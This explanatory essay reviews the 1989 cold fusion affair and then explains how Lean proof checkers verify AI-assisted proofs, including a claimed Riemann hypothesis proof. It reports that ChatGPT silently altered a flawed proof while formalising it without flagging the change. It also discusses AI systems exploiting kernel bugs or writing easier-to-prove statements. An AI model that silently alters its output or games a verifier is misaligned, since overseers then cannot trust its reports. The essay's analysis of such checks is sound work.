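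The minister could still have asked what happened when the jar held ordinary water. Ordinary water contains very little deuterium, so if the heat came from deuterium, it should have vanished. The Energy Research Advisory Board later tabulated the published heat measurements along with each group's control experiments, and it listed no controls for the Utah group.

### The neutrons that a watt of fusion must produce

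The minister could also have asked a nuclear physicist how much radiation the claimed heat implied. Deuterium nuclei normally fuse in two ways, which are about equally common. One produces helium-3 and a neutron and releases 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The other produces tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen, and a proton, and releases 4.03 MeV. The average is 3.65 MeV. One MeV is 1.602 × 10^−13 joules, so

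energy per reaction = 3.65 × 1.602 × 10^−13 = 5.85 × 10^−13 joules.

A watt is one joule per second, which gives

reactions per second per watt = 1 / (5.85 × 10^−13) = 1.7 × 10^12.

Half of these reactions produce a neutron, so each watt of heat comes with about 850 billion neutrons per second.

Neutrons pass easily through glass. At a distance of 1 metre they would have spread over a sphere of about 126,000 square centimetres, so roughly 6.8 million would cross each square centimetre every second. A neutron of this energy crossing a square centimetre of tissue delivers a dose of about 3 × 10^−11 grays (a gray is one joule of radiation energy per kilogram). The dose is therefore

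6.8 × 10^6 × 3 × 10^−11 = 2 × 10^−4 grays per second,

or about 0.7 grays an hour. Around 4 grays of X-rays kill half the people who receive them without treatment, and neutrons do more damage per gray. Someone standing a metre away would probably have a lethal dose within five or six hours. The water bath around the cell would stop some of the neutrons, but Pons and Fleischmann reported runs of more than 100 hours, and they were in good health.

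The minister needed a physicist for the arithmetic, but not to ask how many neutrons the chemists, Pons and Fleischmann, had counted. They gave the figure in their paper, which appeared on 10 April. Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* compares it with the number implied by the heat. For each cubic centimetre of palladium, the heat implied about 10^13 neutrons a second, but the paper reported about 10^4. Pons and Fleischmann acknowledged the gap and attributed most of the heat to "a hitherto unknown nuclear process or processes".

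The missing neutrons ruled out ordinary fusion as the source of any extra heat, but did not prove that there was none. That left either an unknown nuclear process or a mistake in measuring heat. Such mistakes are common, while physicists had studied deuterium fusion for decades without seeing any process of that kind.

### 7 April: Utah votes $5 million

Utah's legislators acted before the paper appeared. Deseret News' *Fletcher will direct U fusion program* reports that their leaders were against a special session on Monday but agreed to one after a briefing on Tuesday afternoon. On 7 April the legislators voted $5 million for research and patents, with only three members against. Governor Norman Bangerter told them, borrowing from scripture, that "hesitation may mean you are damned".

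The vote was more defensible than it looks. If a working discovery would have brought the state $5 billion, a chance of about 1 in 1,000 was enough to justify risking $5 million. The legislators also attached sensible conditions, which Deseret News' *Fusion funds Utah Legislature OKs 5 million to further breakthrough research* describes. Nobody could spend the money until independent scientists had confirmed the experiment. A nine-member council also had to set a deadline, after which any unspent money would go back to the state. Senators worried that scientists and business developers would be too enthusiastic, so they added two members of the public to the council.

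The word "confirmed" was the law's weak point, because Pons and Fleischmann had made several claims, about heat, neutrons, tritium and helium, and a laboratory could confirm one without the others. The condition would have been much harder to satisfy if the law had required a laboratory chosen by the state to find fusion products in proportion to the heat.

### April: confirmations, retractions and a request to Congress

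Four days after the vote, a group at Texas A&M University announced that its cells gave off 20% to 80% more energy than they received. A team at Georgia Tech reported neutrons. Another Texas A&M group and one at Stanford also reported extra heat, but only with heavy water, so their claims passed the ordinary-water test. To newspaper readers, other universities seemed to be confirming the discovery within weeks.

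Several of these confirmations did not last. The Georgia Tech team found that its neutron detector gave false readings when the temperature changed, and withdrew its claim. The first Texas A&M group retracted its heat result in June, when members of the federal panel visited.

Counting early confirmations was misleading because laboratories can announce a positive result after one good run, while a careful negative result takes weeks. If 200 laboratories try an experiment that does not work, and 3% of them make an error that looks like success, the public will hear about six confirmations. Six confirmations from six attempts would be impressive, but in mid-April nobody knew how many laboratories had tried and seen nothing.

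The chemists' response to questions was a better guide. They had also sent a paper to *Nature*, whose editor, John Maddox, asked for more details. They replied that they were too busy and withdrew the paper.

On 26 April Pons and Fleischmann appeared before the House science committee. The university's president, Chase Peterson, suggested Congress provide $25 million to $40 million towards a $100 million institute. A subcommittee had already voted to move $5 million from conventional fusion research to cold fusion, but the full committee refused. The Office of Naval Research gave the two chemists a $1.2 million contract. James Watkins, the energy secretary, took advice from the nuclear chemist Glenn Seaborg, who admitted that the findings baffled him and recommended a panel of chemists and physicists. Paying for a panel first was the better decision, because $25 million was at stake and the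 central numbers differed by a factor of a billion.

### 1 and 2 May: the physicists meet in Baltimore

Nearly forty speakers discussed cold fusion at the American Physical Society's spring meeting. Pons and Fleischmann declined an invitation. The society's press release, *Cold Fusion, Pulsars, and Z Particles at the APS Baltimore Meeting* (1989), summarises what the speakers said.

The chemist Nathan Lewis reported that his group at Caltech had tried several kinds of electrode and solution and, after weeks of recording, had found no heat, neutrons, tritium, helium or gamma rays from the effect. He also had an explanation for the Utah heat. If nobody stirs the liquid, some parts are warmer than others, and a thermometer in a warm spot exaggerates the total. Pons and Fleischmann had calculated, rather than measured, their famous four watts out for one watt in, and they had assumed a cell voltage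 that Lewis thought was about six times too low. A legislator could have discovered this in March by asking whether anyone had measured the four watts.

Researchers at MIT examined the evidence for neutrons, which was a peak in a graph of gamma-ray energies. The peak was narrower than the detector could have produced, and the graph lacked a second feature that real gamma rays would have caused. A group from Yale and Brookhaven National Laboratory used a very sensitive detector and saw no neutrons above the background.

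Steven Jones, a physicist at Brigham Young University, stood by a separate and much smaller claim that his cells gave off a few neutrons. They produced no noticeable heat, so nobody could have used them for power. The Yale group's upper limit on neutron emission was 40 to 100 times lower than the rate he reported, and its spokesman suspected that Jones had been counting the products of cosmic rays.

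Laboratories still disagreed. Two groups from Argentina's atomic energy commission reported opposite results. Douglas Morrison, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, noted that most results from Western Europe were negative while many from Eastern Europe and Asia were positive. A real effect should not vary by region. The negative results included those from the most sensitive detectors. By early May, according to Time's *Fusion Illusion*, none of the major US national laboratories had a positive result.

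Eight of nine scientists on a panel at the meeting indicated by a show of hands that they were 95% confident the heat did not come from fusion, according to an Associated Press report quoted in New Energy Times' *The Jones "Vote" Against Fleischmann and Pons*. A week later, at a meeting of electrochemists in Los Angeles, Pons admitted errors in the neutron measurements but stood by the heat. *Engineering & Science*, a Caltech magazine, judged in 1994 that cold fusion had, for practical purposes, ended on 1 May. By the Los Angeles meeting, less than seven weeks after the press conference, a funder could see independent negative results, a plausible account of the error and a retreat by the claimants.

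### Helium-4 in place of neutrons

Supporters at the University of Utah tried to explain the missing neutrons by proposing that deuterium inside palladium fuses mainly into helium-4, and that the metal lattice absorbs the energy as heat, so no dangerous radiation escapes. Ordinarily, only about one in ten million deuterium fusion reactions produces helium-4, and that reaction releases a gamma ray of 23.85 MeV.

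This makes a prediction of its own. Each reaction would release 23.85 × 1.602 × 10^−13 = 3.82 × 10^−12 joules, and so

helium-4 atoms per second per watt = 1 / (3.82 × 10^−12) = 2.6 × 10^11.

A cell producing one watt for an hour would make about 9.4 × 10^14 atoms of helium. Even if the lattice kept the gamma rays from being detected, the helium would still be detectable.

The best early test used two small palladium wires from Texas A&M that had supposedly given off about 40 milliwatts of extra heat. The Energy Research Advisory Board quotes 43 milliwatts for 100 hours. If the reply were right, that much heat would have come with about 4 × 10^15 atoms of helium-4. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found no sign of helium-4 production, although it could have detected 5 × 10^8 atoms, about eight million times fewer. This was stronger evidence than Caltech's failure to find helium, because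 Caltech's cells had produced no extra heat. The board expected palladium to trap helium, which weakens the possible objection that the helium had escaped from the wires.

Finding some helium would not have proved fusion either, because air contains about five parts per million of it. Around 7 cubic centimetres of air hold as much helium as a one-watt cell would make in an hour, so a small leak could be mistaken for fusion. Cheves Walling, a Utah chemist, reported the expected amount of helium-4 that spring, but it turned out to have come from the air. Two German chemists had made the same mistake with palladium in the 1920s.

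The reply also required several unexpected things to be true at once. Nuclei had to fuse at room temperature, the rarest reaction had to become the most common, and its gamma rays had to disappear. The board noted that neutron capture in nuclear reactors produces gamma rays of comparable energy. If solids could turn that much energy into heat without emitting gamma rays, four decades of reactor measurements would almost certainly have revealed it.

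Some supporters suggested instead that nearly all the reactions produced tritium. But the tritium nuclei would leave the reaction fast enough to fuse with the surrounding deuterium, which would still produce about 10^8 neutrons a second for each watt.

### July to November: Utah pays and the federal panel reports

In July the federal panel said in a draft report that it had found no "convincing evidence" that cold fusion would yield useful energy, and it opposed special funding (Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*). About a week later Utah's council voted unanimously to release $4.5 million, subject to a review of the budget (Los Angeles Times' *Tentative OK for Cold Fusion Funds*).

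The council thought the legal condition had been met. The Deseret News article *State fusion official lambastes U procedure* later quoted an official as saying there seemed to be ample evidence of heat and several duplications, and "therefore we had to release the money". One of the scientists who had duplicated the result had already changed his mind. According to Morrison's newsletter, a university report to the council also listed "silent" organisations that had supposedly confirmed the work without publishing it. Outsiders could not examine unpublished confirmations, so the council should have given them very little weight.

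Better evidence was available on the university's own campus, where physicists had set up detectors in Pons's laboratory while several of his cells were running. In 67 hours they detected no neutrons above the background. They concluded that no cell emitted more than about one neutron a second, whereas ordinary fusion producing one watt would emit nearly a trillion. In August, the Los Angeles Times' *Undaunted by Skepticism* reported their negative findings and the opening of the state's National Cold Fusion Institute. More than a dozen large companies had expressed interest in the institute, but none had given it money.

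In October another panel of prominent scientists disagreed with the first, concluding that artefacts, equipment errors and human errors could not explain the effects, and urged the government to fund research. The university's vice-president for research, James Brophy, told lawmakers that 20 to 30 laboratories had now confirmed some part of the work (Deseret News' *Brophy optimistic that fusion institute will lure investors* (1989)).

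The Department of Energy's panel published its final report in November. Among groups with published or forthcoming papers, five had found extra heat and thirteen had not. Panel members had visited six laboratories and never saw a cell that was supposed to be producing extra heat at the time. When a group that had found extra heat gave its cells or materials to another laboratory, the heat usually did not reappear. Every positive report that the panel could study in detail had experimental problems.

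One problem was how experimenters accounted for energy. Some of the electricity goes into splitting heavy water into gases, and in an open cell the gases carry that energy away, so experimenters subtract it from the input before they look for extra heat. The amount subtracted, in watts, is 1.53 volts times the current. A cell running at 4 volts and 1 ampere receives 4 watts, of which 1.53 are subtracted. If the gases recombine inside the cell, they give that energy back as heat, and the experimenter could report up to 1.53 watts of "excess" heat, or 38% of the input, without any nuclear reaction. Most claimed excesses were well below the amount subtracted. Most groups that used closed cells, which recombine all the gas on purpose and count the heat, found no excess.

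The panel could not explain a few reported bursts of heat. Its co-chairman Norman Ramsey, who won a Nobel Prize in physics that autumn, persuaded the other members to state in a preamble that nobody could yet prove or disprove every claim, because supporters could always attribute a cell's failure to unknown causes. The panel opposed a special programme but favoured modest support for well-designed experiments, and the department accepted its main conclusions the following March (Department of Energy's *Approval of Department's Response to the Energy Research Advisory Board's Report* (1990)).

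Utah's institute closed on 30 June 1991. The industry and federal grants it expected never came, and Peterson resigned after passing off $500,000 of university money as an anonymous donation to the institute (The Christian Science Monitor's *Epitaph Written to Cold-Fusion Follies*). According to the state auditor's letter (the Utah Legislature's *Fusion/Energy Council*, 1993), the institute had spent about $4.4 million on research, and nine law firms had received another $1 million. None of the state's $5 million was left to return.

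### Later reviews and government money

Some researchers carried on, and in late 2003 a group of them asked the Department of Energy to look again. Eighteen reviewers assessed the case. Nine did so by mail, and the other nine also heard a day of presentations from six research groups. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) gives their verdicts:

| Question | Reviewers' answers |
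|---|---|
| Do the cells produce extra heat? | About evenly split |
| Is the evidence for nuclear reactions conclusive? | Two-thirds of those who commented said no, one was convinced and the rest were somewhat convinced |
| Should the government set up a focused programme? | None recommended it |
| Should agencies consider individual, well-designed proposals? | Almost all said yes |

The even split on heat is the best result that cold fusion has had from an official review. But most reviewers on both sides said that experimenters could not repeat the effects reliably, and that the effects had not grown in more than a decade of work. A non-specialist can understand the second point, which is close to one of Langmuir's symptoms. The evidence for helium was also weak. Researchers had detected it in 5 of 16 cells that were reportedly producing extra heat, usually at levels close to the background.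 If helium production were the source of the heat, all 16 cells should have contained it.

In 2015 Google began funding about 30 scientists at several institutions to investigate whether cold fusion had been dismissed too early. They kept quiet until they had results, and in 2019 they reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of cold fusion. They added that nobody had yet convincingly created the conditions under which supporters expect it, including very high concentrations of deuterium in a metal. The group had produced nine peer-reviewed papers by then and was still looking for a single experiment that others could reproduce (University of Maryland's *Scientists Revisit the Cold Case of Cold Fusion*). *The Thunderbird Reactor*, by the chemist Curtis Berlinguette, describes the programme and what followed.

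US government interest also continued. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Technology Forecast* (2009) described research on "low-energy nuclear reactions", the name that most supporters now use, as "increasing and gaining acceptance". In 2021 ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research, held a workshop where a speaker revisited both official reviews (Greco, *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, 2021). The following year it funded a $10 million exploratory programme. ARPA-E can reasonably fund research that it thinks is unlikely to succeed, so the funding is not evidence that it believed the 1989 claim.

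### Fusion in metal targets, 2025 and 2026

Two recent experiments have led to headlines about a revival of cold fusion. In one, reported in *Nature* in August 2025, Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia fired deuterium ions at palladium, and physicists have known since 1934 that such bombardment causes fusion. The group also loaded the palladium with deuterium electrochemically, as Pons and Fleischmann had done. This raised the fusion rate by 15% because it gave the ions more deuterium to hit.

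The University of British Columbia group counted neutrons instead of measuring heat (*Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates*, 2025). Its apparatus produced about a billionth of a watt of fusion power from 15 watts of electricity, according to a summary by Nature Asia. That power corresponds to under a thousand neutrons a second, and the group easily detected a 15% change in that rate. If Pons and Fleischmann's cells had been producing whole watts in the same way, no one could have missed the neutrons.

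*Nature Communications* published a stranger result in July 2026. Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues fired deuterium ions at palladium and titanium foils at lower and lower energies (*Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, 2025 preprint). The fusion rate should have fallen almost to zero, but below about 2,500 electronvolts it levelled off at roughly 10^18 times what theory predicts for isolated nuclei. The team thinks electrons and defects in the metal partly shield the nuclei from each other's repulsion (Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion materials matter*, 2026).

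The factor of 10^18 does not vindicate the 1989 claims, because it multiplies an extraordinarily small rate, and the result is still far too low to produce useful energy. The ions also arrive with tens of thousands of times the energy that atoms have at room temperature. The team identified fusion by detecting the protons and neutrons that it normally produces, which the 1989 cells lacked.

Physicists disagree about what causes the plateau. Konrad Czerski of the University of Szczecin, whose group had seen a similar one earlier, attributes it to deuterium fusing at ordinary thermal energies, according to Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*. If he is right, the 1989 panel was too confident that such fusion does not happen in metals. Even so, the result would be closer to Jones's claim of a few neutrons than to Pons and Fleischmann's claim of several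 watts.

Both experiments grew out of the Google programme, which suggests that its sponsors were right to fund research close to a discredited claim, and that the 2004 reviewers were right to think well of ion-beam work and to recommend studying thin foils loaded with deuterium. Yet Berlinguette believes that Canada's government funded no such research for about 30 years before 2020. The official reviews had rejected one claim and left the surrounding questions open, but many scientists and funders avoided the whole area. The loss looks modest so far, since the most likely application is a compact neutron source, but a funder could have prevented it with a few small grants.

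### Which checks worked, and when

| Check | When an overseer could use it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a run with ordinary water | 23 March 1989 | Early warning |
| Comparing the neutrons with the heat | 10 April at the latest | Right, early |
| Watching how the claimants answered questions | April | Early warning |
| Results from laboratories with sensitive detectors | 1–2 May | Right, early |
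| The Department of Energy's panel | July in draft, November in full | Right, but after Utah's vote |
| Looking for helium in the palladium | By November 1989 | Right, late |
| Seeing whether the effect grew with better experiments | By 2004 | Right, very late |
| The chemists' reputations | 23 March | Misled |
| Publication in a journal | 10 April | Misled |
| Counting confirmations | April to October | Misled |
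| Utah's requirement of confirmation | July | Misled |
| The October panel | October | Misled |

The neutron comparison worked best because it used a number that Pons and Fleischmann could not adjust. Anyone who accepted their figure for the heat could calculate how many neutrons ordinary fusion would have produced and compare that with the number reported in their paper. The check did not require anyone else to build a cell.

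The chemists submitted their paper on 11 March and it was in print by 10 April, so its publication was little evidence that the heat was real. Publication misled people who took it as a mark of approval, but it helped anyone who had a nuclear physicist read the paper, because the neutron figures in it were very informative.

The table leaves out falsifiability because cold fusion, like astrology, was testable whether or not it was true. Utah's legislators had reason to risk money on cold fusion in early April. By July the council had the Baltimore results and the federal draft, and it could have let the money go back to the state.

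## Proofs that a computer can check

Anyone could repeat the arithmetic that counted against cold fusion. In mathematics, a computer can now check an entire proof in the same way, even one that no person has read. This check is stronger evidence than any referee's opinion, but overseers need to know exactly what the computer has checked.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that the checking goes all the way down to the basic rules of logic, which usually takes too many steps to do by hand. Most mathematicians who use a proof assistant choose Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Here is a small theorem in Lean, with its proof:

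```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b k m : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
    a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before ":= by" is the statement, which is that if a is twice a whole number k and b is twice a whole number m, then a + b is twice k + m. In other words, the sum of two even numbers is even. The last line is the proof. It replaces a with 2 × k and b with 2 × m, then multiplies out 2 × (k + m) using a fact from Lean's library. Both sides of the equation are now 2 × k + 2 × m, so Lean accepts the theorem. If the right side of the statement were 2 × (k + m) + 1, the two sides would differ and Lean would report an error.

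Lean expands such instructions into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks them. The rest of Lean helps people and AI systems find proofs. A mistake there should do no harm, because the kernel still has to accept the result.

Checking a proof can be far easier than finding it, just as multiplying 83 by 97 is easier than finding the factors of 8,051. Someone who tried dividing 8,051 by each prime number in order would fail 22 times before reaching 83. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems. If each step of a ten-step proof could use any of them, there would be about 6 × 10^54 sequences to consider, but a checker only has to go through the ten steps it is given.

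Translating proofs into formal language was the hard part until recently. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years to formalise. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis says that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, all the points where the zeta function equals zero have real part 1/2. This limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value.

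The claimed proof came without a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files, with about 17 million lines of code and no comments. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages but later said this was a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026).

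A reader using the warning signs for false breakthroughs would have had good reason to ignore all this. But the next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Unlike the Hyderabad committee that had endorsed Eswaran's proof, they published checks that anyone with a large enough computer could repeat. Alpöge's timeline for the work ran from 6 October to 16 November, while the fastest checker verified the finished proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

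### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask when someone says that Lean has checked a proof. They appeared in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and the certificate answers them one by one:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
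3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

People have to read a formal statement to check that it expresses the intended theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had done this before any proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the statement, which was written too early for anyone to have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's code. Specialists in Lean and number theory have since examined the statement. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two short files contain everything Alpöge claims to have proved, while the other 175,185 files supply the proof. The two files also show that the "generalised" hypothesis in the announcement covers only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, although mathematicians often use the name more broadly.

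Volunteers also combined the proof with earlier Lean work to derive Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is some further evidence that the formal statement states the hypothesis correctly.

Many statements are much harder to check. Buzzard mentions a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that needs over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to state it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that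 the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did. In a discussion that Rute began with *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), Timothy Chow pointed out that a claim about an obscure lemma is much harder to verify than one about a well-known conjecture, because an ordinary referee will struggle to match the lemma to its formal version.

Code compiles if Lean can process all of it without an error. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he had compiled every file at MIT by the afternoon of the announcement. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the same result from the University of Waterloo. Dozens of other people also compiled the code.

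Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for the work until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard had a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. He therefore had no obvious interest in finding that Claude had done it first.

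A proof can compile in Lean without being fully checked, because Lean lets authors leave gaps with the placeholder "sorry" and some settings skip the kernel entirely. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports finding a bug that made Lean display a bogus proof as checked. The bug affected the version of Lean that Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, which is a good reason to run further checks outside Lean's normal display.

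Lean's *Comparator* checks whether a proof matches the statement it is supposed to prove. Someone the overseer trusts writes a file containing only the statement, and the claimant supplies a file with the proof. Comparator then checks that both files use the same statement and definitions, that the proof assumes only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts it. A tool like this would have rejected the supposed proof that P does not equal NP whose main theorem had the right name but stated only "True".

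For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a separate file that stated the hypothesis using only Mathlib. Comparator and a second program, con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in that file. The proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

**Bugs in the kernel.** Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a kernel bug that lets one through can be used to "prove" anything. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add 1 when it's odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, Chris Bailey's separately written checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program.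 Developers had already fixed nanoda's bug, but Kumar's proof passed a week-old version. Developers fixed the kernel's bug an hour after it was reported.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson writes that he knows of no case where a separate checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. Such errors have been rare, so there have been few chances to catch one. But Paulson's objection does show that if an AI can search both the kernel and a second checker for bugs, the second checker adds less than one might expect.

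Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, therefore wanted a checker that came with its own proof of correctness. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the result, con-leche, which has a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause errors, so Breitner also had AI translate it into another programming language, as con-ron, and used another tool to verify the translation (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

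Lean's own kernel, nanoda, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted the Riemann proof. Claude also helped with the checking. It wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Someone worried about this can rely instead on nanoda, which is not Anthropic's work, and on the dozens of people who reproduced exactly the same exported proof on their own machines.

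### How a wrong definition can make a true theorem worthless

Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A prime is a number n, at least 2, whose only divisors are 1 and n. The formal definition should therefore say that every divisor d of n satisfies

d = 1 or d = n.

If the author types d ≤ n instead of d = n, every number from 2 upwards counts as "prime", including 4, 6 and 9, because no divisor of a number is larger than the number. The conjecture then becomes trivial, because any even number n above 2 equals 2 + (n − 2), and both parts are at least 2. Every kernel would rightly accept the proof, because the theorem as typed is true, but it is no longer a theorem about primes.

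Sonny built several small demonstrations of this kind in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*. In one, 1 is prime, and others seem to show that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the tricks passed every automatic check, and only a person who read the definitions could catch them.

Buzzard gives an example of the opposite mistake. Fermat's Last Theorem says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a version that omits "positive" is false because 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. This mistake is much less dangerous, because nobody can prove the false version unless the kernel has a bug. An overseer should worry more about mistakes that make a statement easier to prove, particularly when an AI system wrote both the statement and the proof.

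A non-expert can ask what a definition implies in familiar cases. In the Goldbach example, asking whether 4 counts as prime would be enough. This is harder with objects that few people know well. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the about 5,600 lines of definitions behind a recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in algebra.

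### A human proof posted the same day

About an hour after Alpöge's result became widely known, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that proposed another proof of the generalised hypothesis. Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that Masullo had used no AI, and that Brian Conrad, a specialist at Stanford, had been examining the draft for months and that it looked good so far. They had planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing before announcing anything.

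About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the draft that they found with the help of different AI models, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by Masullo's own account, the draft is far from ready.

Most non-experts would have found Masullo's draft more credible at first, because people could read it and a leading specialist had spent months on it. Vakil was also president of the American Mathematical Society. Persiflage's *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), written by a number theorist, says that posting the draft was a mistake because it implied an endorsement. Conrad had not claimed that the proof was finished, and Vakil called it only a proposed proof.

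Nobody can yet rely on Masullo's draft as a proof, but the reported problems don't show that the approach is hopeless. People release drafts partly to find gaps, and an AI's objection can also be wrong. A reader of a long written proof has to judge whether each gap is serious, whereas a kernel accepts a formal proof only if it has no gaps.

### When the code and the paper differ

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof was meant to show that a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. OpenAI released both a paper and Lean code, so unlike in Alpöge's release, the text could differ from the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof does not correspond to the one in the paper.

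They first show how this can happen with a simple example. Let

p(x) = x^3 − x^2 − x + 1.

Bastounis and colleagues wrote a deliberately wrong proof of a true statement, that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof uses the factorisation p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)^2 and treats both factors as never negative in this range. But at x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) = 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)^2(x + 1), where the first factor is a square and the second is never negative when x is at least −1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn the wrong proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation without flagging the change. Lean accepted the result, although the written proof was still wrong.

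The researchers found two mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's work. In one, the paper says that a certain bound needs four extra derivatives of a function, which measure how it changes, but the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. In the other, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, using a different argument. GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes to report each mismatch, though the researchers had told it where to look.

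The Lean check establishes that the final theorem, as stated in the code, follows from Lean's axioms, but not that every lemma in the paper is true as written or that the paper's argument works. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Someone who only wants to know whether such a flow can break down can rely on the code, once people have checked the formal statement. A mathematician who wants to reuse the bound with four derivatives needs a referee, or a Lean proof of that exact bound.

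The paper also gives a more general argument that faithfully translating mathematical text is, in the worst case, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The argument applies to a method that must work on every possible text, so a specialist can still compare one lemma with its formal version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

### Results that people have not yet digested

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026) listed three new AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Another was a Navier–Stokes result that was stronger than OpenAI's because it needed no outside force on the fluid. The table adds the two other cases from this section.

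| Result | What people could read at the time | What Lean had been used to check |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of Euler flows | A readable proof | The theorem |
| Breakdown of Navier–Stokes flows without an outside force | A paper with a clear strategy that still needed proper writing | The theorem |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | No written proof | The theorem |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result | A paper | The theorem, partly by other arguments |
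| Masullo's draft | 940 pages with reported problems | Nothing |

A result that mathematicians have not yet digested can still be just as certain. But mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, since that may help them prove others. Persiflage tells students that the goal of mathematics is to understand, not to be first. The code is enough for a bank that only needs a theorem to be true, but a funder judging what research might follow from it needs people who understand the ideas.

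That work began at once. Rubinstein used several AI models to write a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, but it still takes thirteen steps for granted. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic used Claude to produce a more readable edition of the code, with about 478,000 lines compared with about 17.5 million in the original (Dehaye, 2026, *News from the front lines of AI disruption*). Mathematicians can safely shorten a formal proof, even before they understand it, because the kernel can check each new version. A team led by Johan Commelin checked and simplified a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze without fully understanding its proof, according to a 2026 presentation from the Lean project.

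Some mathematicians are still uneasy about believing a proof that nobody has followed. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results checked in Lean, but that doing so is basically an appeal to authority. Most people do have to trust whoever read the statement and ran the programs. However, those people have a much smaller task than judging the whole proof, and anyone who doubts the answer can run the programs again.

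### Where formal checking works

Formal checking works best for claims that follow from definitions and assumptions that people can write down completely. It suits mathematics, much of theoretical computer science and the mathematical side of cryptography. It can also work for software, because a program is a formal object.

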